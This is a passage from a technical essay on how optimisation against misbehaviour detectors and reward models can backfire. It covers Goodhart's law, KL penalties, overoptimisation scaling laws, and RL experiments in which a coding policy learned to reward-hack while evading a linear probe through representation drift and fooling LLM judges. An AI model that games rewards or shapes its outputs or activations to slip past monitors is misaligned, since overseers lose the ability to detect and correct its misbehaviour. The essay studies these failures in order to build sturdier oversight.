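(The exponential column uses a Laplace distribution and the power-law column a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

To score −10, an acceptable answer needs an error of −10 and a misbehaving one needs an error of −12. Under normal noise, an error of −12 is billions of times rarer than one of −10, so the answer is almost certainly acceptable. Under power-law noise, an error of −12 is still about half as common as one of −10. At more extreme scores the two errors become closer in frequency, so the score carries less and less information. The power-law detector is still the best of the three at a score of 0, so it would look best in a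 check on ordinary answers.

Normally distributed noise is the mild case, because selection keeps helping even as the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens among the selected answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove results for other distributions, again for a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error, where higher values are better.

- If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal among selected answers rises at first and then stays constant below its maximum. Beyond that point the measure and the goal have zero correlation among the selected answers.
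- If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law with finite variance, the average goal rises, then drops sharply and returns to where it was without selection.
- If both follow power laws, the outcome depends on the relative thickness of the tails. A thicker tail on the goal makes the measure an excellent guide at the extreme. A thicker tail on the error makes the correlation negative.

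The negative correlation arises because, when a power-law error exceeds some threshold, the average excess grows in proportion to the threshold. A poor answer needs a bigger error than a good one to be selected, so among selected answers, the poor ones have a higher measure on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough warning that, under power-law error, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates (about as selective as best-of-7) can be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99.

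When the error is independent of behaviour, as in these cases, the developer can at worst lose all the benefit of selection in the limit. The result can be worse than the starting point only if the error depends on behaviour, as in the three-kinds example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but thicker tails where the goal is worse. As the developer selects more strictly on the measure, the average value of the goal falls without limit.

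The names for these outcomes have changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speak of a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation among top scores is near zero, and of a strong one when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look mainly at the average goal instead:

- Under a benign Goodhart's law, the correlation tends to zero but the average goal still tends to its maximum.
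- Under a weak one, the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Under a strong one, it tends to its minimum.

Goodhart's law is therefore benign when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. A uniform goal with power-law error shows the strong form by the 2024 definition but the weak form by the 2025 definition, because the goal's average returns to its starting value but doesn't fall below it. In the three-kinds example, best-of-n shows the strong form because misbehaviour tends to 100%, and screening at a fixed threshold shows the weak form.

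Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence in two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. When the developer keeps only answers whose measure exceeds a high cut-off m, the average goal is about:

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When c is zero, the fraction equals k, the share of a drop in score that is real under random error. The fraction is positive whenever a exceeds b, whatever the covariance, so that case is benign.

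In their other case, the goal has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selection drives the average goal towards zero, its minimum. For one choice of tail, the average is about 1/m² at a cut-off of m, or 0.0025 at a cut-off of 20. A thinner tail makes the average fall faster. To predict the outcome, a developer would therefore need to know which answers have large errors, as well as how thick the tail is.

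### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that adding a KL penalty to avoid extreme scores can fail completely. The paper writes the proxy reward U as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

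Kwa and colleagues' central theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite mean, that the policy writes text token by token, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Then for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of utility. If utility is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the starting policy has almost the same average utility, so nearly all of the extra reward comes from error. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

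The construction moves a small amount of probability onto outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the starting policy. If a new policy produces rewards above t = 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, its average reward rises by about 15 points and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires such rewards in only one of every 100,000 outputs, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a reward above t were instead e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

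The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case true utility might grow too. They also prove that relaxing the KL penalty towards zero makes the optimal policy's utility grow without limit if the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, the utility has no upper bound, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

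The same divide appears without a KL penalty, when the developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and raises that threshold. In this setting, both results assume independence.

- If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the utility has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, average utility returns to its starting value.
- If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and the utility has a finite mean and no upper bound, average utility grows without limit.

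The second result depends heavily on the error being independent of utility. In a counterexample without independence, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. All the tails are light and the error averages zero at every level of utility, but high scores come almost entirely from cases where utility is between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting utility as 0, though the calculation appears to give 1. Either value is finite, whereas utility would grow without limit if the error were independent.

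Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of real reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. A direct search for high-reward sequences found only small gains, on text so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats for less than 0.03 points of reward. Other researchers have nevertheless measured overoptimisation in reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility is the cause. They did not test misbehaviour detectors, whose tails may differ.

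### Probabilities and logits

A probe usually computes an unbounded number, the logit, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability p between 0 and 1. The logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.001 corresponds to a logit of −6.9 and a probability of one in a billion to −20.7.

If the developer ranks answers by the detector alone, best-of-n picks the same answer either way, because the sigmoid preserves order unless rounding creates ties. Ties can reduce misbehaviour. Suppose a judge with whole-number scores gives 0 both to honest answers and to the clean-scoring misbehaviour in the three-kinds example, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. The misbehaviour rate then settles at 1.2%, as with screening. This matches Iyengar's result for grouped scores, where the limit is the precision of the whole top group. Coarse scores make a judge's threshold hard to tune, but here they protect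 against extreme selection.

The choice of score matters once the developer weighs the score against something else. A probability cannot go below 0, so it cannot have heavy tails, and the theorem on catastrophic Goodhart does not apply to a penalty based on it. But the developer has to bound each output's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues note that applying a sigmoid to the average reward over all outputs makes matters worse. Extra reward soon adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best policies keep their KL divergence near zero, and their utility stays near its starting value.

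Bounding the detector's score does not prevent ordinary extremal Goodhart. Suppose the developer applies a penalty of w times the score and a KL penalty with weight β. The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(−w × score / β) and rescales. In the three-kinds example, let the detector give honest answers a probability of 0.05, flagged misbehaviour 0.95 and clean-scoring misbehaviour 0.001. With the best w/β for each, a penalty on the probability lowers misbehaviour from 20% to 1.8%, while a penalty on the logit lowers it only to 7.4%. The probability penalty does better because the sigmoid compresses differences between low scores. The gap between honest answers and the cleanest misbehaviour is 5% of the gap between honest answers and flagged misbehaviour on the probability scale, compared with 67% on the logit scale. Too large a penalty on the probability still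 increases misbehaviour, which reaches 63% at w/β = 100.

Bounding also causes problems when severity varies widely. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped rewards give it no incentive to avoid huge losses. A detector that assigns a probability of 0.99 to both a trivial fib and a dangerous lie has the same weakness.

### An early test with a sycophancy probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used an unbounded score in best-of-n and measured sycophancy separately. They trained a linear probe on about 400 labelled examples to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's activations. They then removed the probe's sigmoid and subtracted a multiple of the logit from the reward. They chose the multiple so that, across 32 replies to the same prompt, the probe's term varied about three-quarters as much as the reward.

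In the test, a language model commented on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged which comments were more positive. The measure of sycophancy was the positivity gap, which is the share of poems for which the "like" prompt produced a more positive comment than the neutral prompt, minus the share for which the "dislike" prompt did. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

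When Papadatos and Freedman selected on the reward model UltraRM alone, the gap widened as n rose to 32, but it narrowed when they subtracted the probe's score. In a smaller test on 100 poems with another reward model, Starling-RM, selecting on the reward alone narrowed the gap, and subtracting the probe's score narrowed it further. The final measurement did not use the probe, so these results are evidence of a real change in behaviour. The judge, GPT-4, was noisy. In a check on 20 poems, its verdict changed 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. One of the probe's four training sets also consisted of comments on poems, which made the test easier than one on an unfamiliar kind of sycophancy would have been.

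Stronger selection might still have reversed the gain. If 1% of the comments had been sycophantic but scored better than all the others, best-of-32 would have picked one for more than a quarter of the prompts, and the damage would probably have been noticeable. At 0.1%, it would have picked one for only 3% of prompts, too few to notice in a sample of 300 poems.

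## What do the scaling results on reward models predict?

The examples above used invented mixtures of answers, so they show that selection can backfire but not how much selection is safe in practice. The most careful measurements come from studies of reward models, which score answers for quality much as detectors score them for misbehaviour, except that a high score is good. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true quality of a model's answers changes as a developer optimises harder against a reward model. They summarised the results in two equations that later researchers have tested, extended and partly revised.

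### A gold model in place of people

Tracking true quality at many levels of optimisation would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as their measure of true quality. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set aside 10% for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

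They then optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Throughout, they recorded both the proxy score and the gold score, on a scale where the starting policy averages 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

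This design makes the true target easy to measure, but it leaves out errors in the labels. Its labels are correct by definition, whereas in real training they may not match what people want.

### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

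best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains shrink and reverse. Both depend on the reward model and the optimiser, so α differs between best-of-n and RL. The researchers chose the formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from theory. They note that the RL formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

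Setting the derivative of R to zero gives the point beyond which further optimisation lowers R. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). For RL, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

To turn a best-of-n peak into a number of draws, a developer can use the earlier formula for the divergence. To derive it, rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the starting policy, u is uniform. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which leaves:

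KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table uses made-up coefficients for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at about 147 draws, but six draws already give three-quarters of that gain, so a developer who stops well short of the estimated peak loses little. Past the peak, the gain shrinks slowly and would disappear only after about 24 million draws.

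For RL, suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The peak is at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gold score of 1.5. Lowering β by a quarter, to 0.15, moves the peak to 403 nats, whereas the same proportional change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 4.0 to 7.1 nats. Because the RL peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small error in the estimated coefficients can make the predicted peak useless. Measuring the true target during training is therefore safer than relying on a forecast.

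Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well, but they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For RL, the same α worked for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. These trends make it possible to predict the peak gold score for a given size of reward model.

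More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same data did not help, but training on four times as much fresh data did. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

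"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the reward model sooner.

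At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping training sooner would. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

The experiments also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisers. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. In best-of-n, divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in PPO without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak.

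Divergence counts every change to the policy, whether or not it affects the score. If a model learns to open every answer with a phrase it previously used once in a hundred answers, it diverges by 4.6 nats but may otherwise behave exactly as before. By the earlier calculation, a rise in test overwriting from 1% to 50% takes only 1.6 nats. A limit of 5 nats would allow either change, so a divergence that was safe with one optimiser is weak evidence of what is safe with another.

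### Reading α and β as Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, one of the variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. If random error were the only problem, the gold score would also grow in proportion to d, but more slowly. For example, if the proxy gained 2 points per unit of d and α were 1, half of the apparent gain would be noise.

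"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as optimisation moves answers away from those in the reward model's training data. This fits the finding that β falls as reward models get larger, since larger models should handle unfamiliar answers better. But it is an interpretation, because the experiments did not separate the mechanisms. For instance, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these curves.

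The scaling laws do not cover adversarial Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that the trends might break down once models can manipulate a reward model on purpose.

### Revisions since 2022

The basic rise and fall has held up in other setups. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with openly available models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same shape for PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It also appears when the true target is correct answers rather than another reward model's score. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n selection first raises and then lowers accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. With the paper's remedy, pessimistic scoring, accuracy keeps improving as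 n grows.

Coste and colleagues also tried to prevent overoptimisation. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human annotators. With either method, best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, even with flipped labels. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimisation when labels were flipped.

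In PPO, scoring cautiously with an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, removing overoptimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. That drop would be expected if a penalty works like early stopping. The benefit of combining a penalty with an ensemble is a new finding, since Gao and colleagues tested single reward models.

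In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, and some faults survived because every member made the same mistake. Shared mistakes also limit combinations of misbehaviour detectors.

Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with three such algorithms and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased. When limits on divergence were loose, win rates often peaked after training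 on a quarter of the data.

The RL law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but do not show which formula is right. Models with 6.9 billion parameters were also less prone to overoptimisation than those with 1 billion. This need not contradict the earlier finding on policy size, because in these algorithms the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better proxy.

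Another question is whether a developer can escape the peak by retraining the reward model along the way. Gao and colleagues derived a prediction from their RL law. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time and unchanged coefficients, each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The sum is:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. This offsets some of the loss associated with β but does not reduce the noise reflected in α.

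Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, collecting preferences on the latest policy's answers each time. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and training each new reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The reward models also became more accurate from round to round, so the assumption of constant coefficients did not hold. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but these experiments give no reason to trust the exact size it predicts.

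The most substantial recent revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a developer can gain from M preference comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats. They model the task as picking the best of many answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than:

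σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is smaller, the limit grows with √K, in line with the early part of the curves from 2022. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the data limit very slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

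Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's peak average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when labels were noisy. With clean labels, the tests favoured √(ln M) for both larger proxies. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula.

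The experiments found each peak using the gold model, which a developer would not have, and approximated RL by reweighting sampled answers without training a policy. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. A probe trained on 400 examples may generalise far beyond them or may fail on the first unfamiliar kind of lie, and the formula can't predict which.

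### From reward models to detectors

The general pattern probably carries over to a detector whose continuous score a developer keeps pushing down, although the formulas are harder to transfer. Early selection should bring most of the benefit, and larger and better-trained detectors should withstand more optimisation. The developer will not be able to tell from the score when behaviour starts to get worse.

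A pass-or-fail detector changes the curve in best-of-n because the divergence from the original model can be far lower than the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, suggests. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the bound keeps growing.

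The same reasoning applies to detector A, which flags 22% of answers. If best-of-n chooses at random among the unflagged answers, the divergence can't exceed −ln 0.78, or 0.25 nats, while the usual formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. As with screening, the misbehaviour rate levels off and doesn't rise again. A threshold gives less protection in RL, because RL can make undetected kinds of misbehaviour more common.

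Rare misbehaviour makes extrapolation riskier. In the earlier example, 0.1% of answers contain misbehaviour that scores cleaner than honest answers, and 19.9% contain misbehaviour that the detector flags. The best-of-n law, fitted to the improvements at n = 2 and n = 3, predicts that the whole benefit will be gone by n = 26. In fact, some benefit remains until n = 224, where the fitted law predicts a misbehaviour rate of 61% and the true rate is back at 20%. The true rate drops quickly, stays low for a long time and then climbs, a shape that the law's two coefficients cannot capture. Reward models may follow smooth laws because their scores combine many small errors, whereas one rare blind spot can determine a detector's results.

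True reward may fall from the start of optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can respond to stronger optimisation: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. With positive coefficients, the best-of-n law allows only a rise followed by a fall. Optimising against a detector could easily produce immediate decline. If 19% of answers contained misbehaviour that scored better than acceptable answers, and only 1% contained misbehaviour that the detector flagged, choosing the better-scoring of two answers would raise the rate of misbehaviour from 20% to 34%.

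Any such curve is also hard to measure because misbehaviour is rare. A gold model can easily score every answer, but people often have to check for real misbehaviour by hand. A developer would need about 2,400 labelled answers at each level of optimisation to distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 1% from 0.5% by two standard errors. For lies, the labels may also be wrong, which is the kind of error that the synthetic setup excludes.

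Perhaps the largest difference is the task reward. In the 2022 experiments, the proxy was the only thing the policy had to optimise, so gold scores fell only because of the proxy's errors. A detector usually works against another reward, and that reward may favour misbehaviour. With the 3.0-point penalty described earlier, cheating in the coding environment earns 3.5 − 3 × TPR points on average. An honest answer that compiles earns 0.5 + 3q − 3 × FPR, where q is the probability that the model solves the problem honestly. Cheating earns more whenever:

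TPR − FPR < 1 − q

At the probe's middle threshold, the true positive rate is 51% and the false positive rate is 9.6%, so cheating earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than about 59% of the time. Training can therefore increase misbehaviour even if the detector's error rates never change. A law with d as its only variable leaves out the solve rate, q, and d combines changes made to earn the task reward with changes that affect the detector score.

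No one appears to have published a scaling law that gives the rate of real misbehaviour as a function of optimisation pressure against a detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but it varies model size and the detector's TPR while aiming for a fixed divergence of 0.15 nats, so its results don't show how misbehaviour changes with d. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports finding no paper that directly measures a related law, for the effort needed to keep a particular risk below a fixed level as models grow.

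Canale then fitted a power law to existing data on attacks against text classifiers. The defensive training compute needed to bring the attacks' success rate below 10% grew as the classifier's parameter count to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a classifier ten times as large would need about four times as much. Pretraining compute would grow by more than that, but the attackers in those experiments altered inputs to fool a classifier, whereas an RL policy learns from the detector's outputs over many updates.

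## Under reinforcement learning, does a model learn to behave or to pass the detector?

When a developer adds a detector to an RL reward, training favours whichever kind of answer gets more reward after penalties. Honest work can get more reward than misbehaviour even with a fairly inaccurate detector, but this depends on how accurate the detector remains as the policy changes.

### When misbehaviour stops paying

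Let Δ be the extra reward that misbehaviour earns over honest work without a detector, and let λ be the penalty for a flagged answer. On average, a misbehaving answer loses λ × TPR and an honest one loses λ × FPR. Honest work earns more when:

λ(TPR − FPR) > Δ

A detector's effect on the model's incentive depends only on the difference between its true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR). A detector that flags every answer has a TPR of 100%, but its FPR is also 100%, so it lowers all rewards equally and leaves the incentive unchanged.

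In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, 3.0 points. They assume the model solves roughly 35% of problems when cheating usually takes off, and calculate that against a detector with 90% accuracy, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The formula gives the same figures, with 3.5 − 3 × 0.9 = 0.8 for cheating and 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.25 for honest work. Without a detector, the rewards would be 3.5 and 1.55, so Δ is 1.95 and TPR − FPR has to exceed 1.95 / 3 = 0.65 for honest work to earn more. A detector that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer breaks even at 82.5% accuracy, a figure calculated here from the paper's inputs and not reported in it.

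The table applies the same calculation to the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Cheating earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe, middle threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
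| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Judge: GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

If these rates stayed fixed, cheating would increase expected reward against the probe at either threshold. It would do so slightly against Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, and not at all against the other two judges. The size of the penalty matters as much as the choice of detector. With a penalty of 1.5 points, TPR − FPR would have to exceed 1.3 to remove the incentive to cheat, which is impossible even for a perfect detector. With a penalty of 6 points, it would only have to exceed 0.325, which the probe does at its middle threshold.

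These averages hide differences between problems. Even with the 90% detector, honest work earns more reward than cheating only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. Because Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, hard problems can keep reinforcing cheating even when honest work earns more reward on average.

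### Random errors and errors that a policy can learn

A TPR of 90% can describe two different detectors. One misses each cheating answer with a probability of 10%, whatever the answer looks like. The other always catches the kinds of cheating that make up 90% of cases before training and always misses the rest.

Suppose a policy starts with 90% honest answers and 10% cheating answers, with the same rewards as in the coding environment. Honest answers earn 1.25 points on average, and a cheating answer earns 0.5 if the detector catches it and 3.5 if not. With a KL penalty of weight β, as in the earlier example, the optimal policy reweights each answer by exp(reward / β), so a larger 1/β means stronger optimisation. The table treats each kind of answer as one option with its average reward.

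| 1/β | Cheating, random misses | Cheating, fixed blind spot | TPR with the fixed blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 13% | 31% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 51% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 90% | 0.1% |

A detector that misses cheating at random and one that always misses the same kind would get the same score in a test before training. With the first detector, every kind of cheating gets an average reward of 0.8, so all kinds become rarer. With the second, the kind it misses gets a reward of 3.5 every time, and the policy shifts towards it until the detector catches almost nothing.

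The TPR in the inequality must therefore be the rate on the misbehaviour that the policy currently chooses, which can be very different from the rate on a validation set. Likewise, the FPR must be the rate on the policy's current honest answers, because training changes those too. A developer can estimate both rates during training by labelling a sample of recent answers, if trustworthy labels are available.

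### What happened in the coding environment

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Each training step used 16 prompts with 16 answers per prompt, and runs in the coding environment lasted 400 steps. They repeated every configuration with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacked if answers exploiting the loophole came to outnumber correct ones. They also counted runs in which the model's rate of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

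All ten runs hacked without a detector, and most runs still did when the probe or the Qwen3 235B judge was used as a penalty. The policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the starting model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer problems than policies trained in an environment without the loophole.

To isolate the effect of learnable errors, Wong and colleagues built simulated detectors by randomly flipping some correct labels, which left no pattern for the policy to learn. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at suppressing cheating and preserving performance, although the real ones were at least 70% accurate before training. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness and the randomness of its errors may matter more than its initial accuracy.

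The comparison between the probe and the simulated 70% detector is less striking than it looks. The probe's overall accuracy was 76%, but its TPR − FPR was 0.41, almost the same as the simulated detector's 0.40. Under both, cheating had a higher expected reward than honest work from the start, so the probe's failure can be explained without evasion. The judge is better evidence of evasion, because its initial error rates gave cheating and honest work almost the same expected reward.

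#### How evasion of the probe developed

A cheating answer can get a low probe score because of its text or because of how the model represents that text. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues scored each answer twice, once with the current policy's activations and once with the starting model's. If the text already gets a low score with the starting model's activations, they call this semantic evasion. Representation drift is the policy's score minus the starting model's, so a negative value means that the policy now represents the same text in a way that lowers the probe score.

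In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned semantic evasion, meaning cheating that the probe already misjudged. Representation drift followed once cheating was common, and averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1 by the end of training. Testing only the final model would not reveal this order. Drift was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and one nearby layer, while probes on earlier and later layers showed little or none. The policy received the penalty only through its reward, so a policy can learn to shift its activations without direct access to the probe.

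Better training data helped, but only partly. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on examples of the actual loophole from three earlier runs in which the model had exploited it. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, and its reported accuracy implies a TPR − FPR of about 0.87, well above break-even. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty, no cheating broke out and there was no drift. However, it would rarely be practical for a developer to run training once just to build a detector for an exact repeat. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but drift reached −0.32.

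A policy can also become harder to monitor while it behaves well. In one run with the loose probe threshold, no cheating appeared, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. The policy drifted in a way that reduced these penalties, and by step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a fixed set of cheating answers. It caught 48% of them using the trained policy's activations, down from 89%. The change was not visible in the reward or the answers, and if the policy had started cheating later, the probe would probably have missed about half of it.

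#### How evasion of the judge developed

Cheating answers that fooled the judge tended to differ from other cheating answers in presentation rather than in what the code did. Wong and colleagues used a language model to propose features of the answers, then tested whether 70 features correlated with the judge's accuracy on cheating answers. Three or four should have passed the usual significance test by chance, but 37 did. The correlations were small, and the significance levels are approximate because answers from the same run are not independent.

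Under the judge's penalty, some features linked to cheating that the judge missed became much more common, and one rose from 5% to 29% of cheating answers. The feature most strongly linked to getting caught fell from 42% to 6%. But the two features most strongly linked to missed cheating also became rarer, which would be surprising if the policy had learned to exploit the judge's greatest weaknesses.

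Evasion also carried over to other judges. On the first three seeds, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Wong and colleagues then scored the same answers with three judges that had not been used in training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, though the confidence intervals are wide, running from 12% to 51% across the three.

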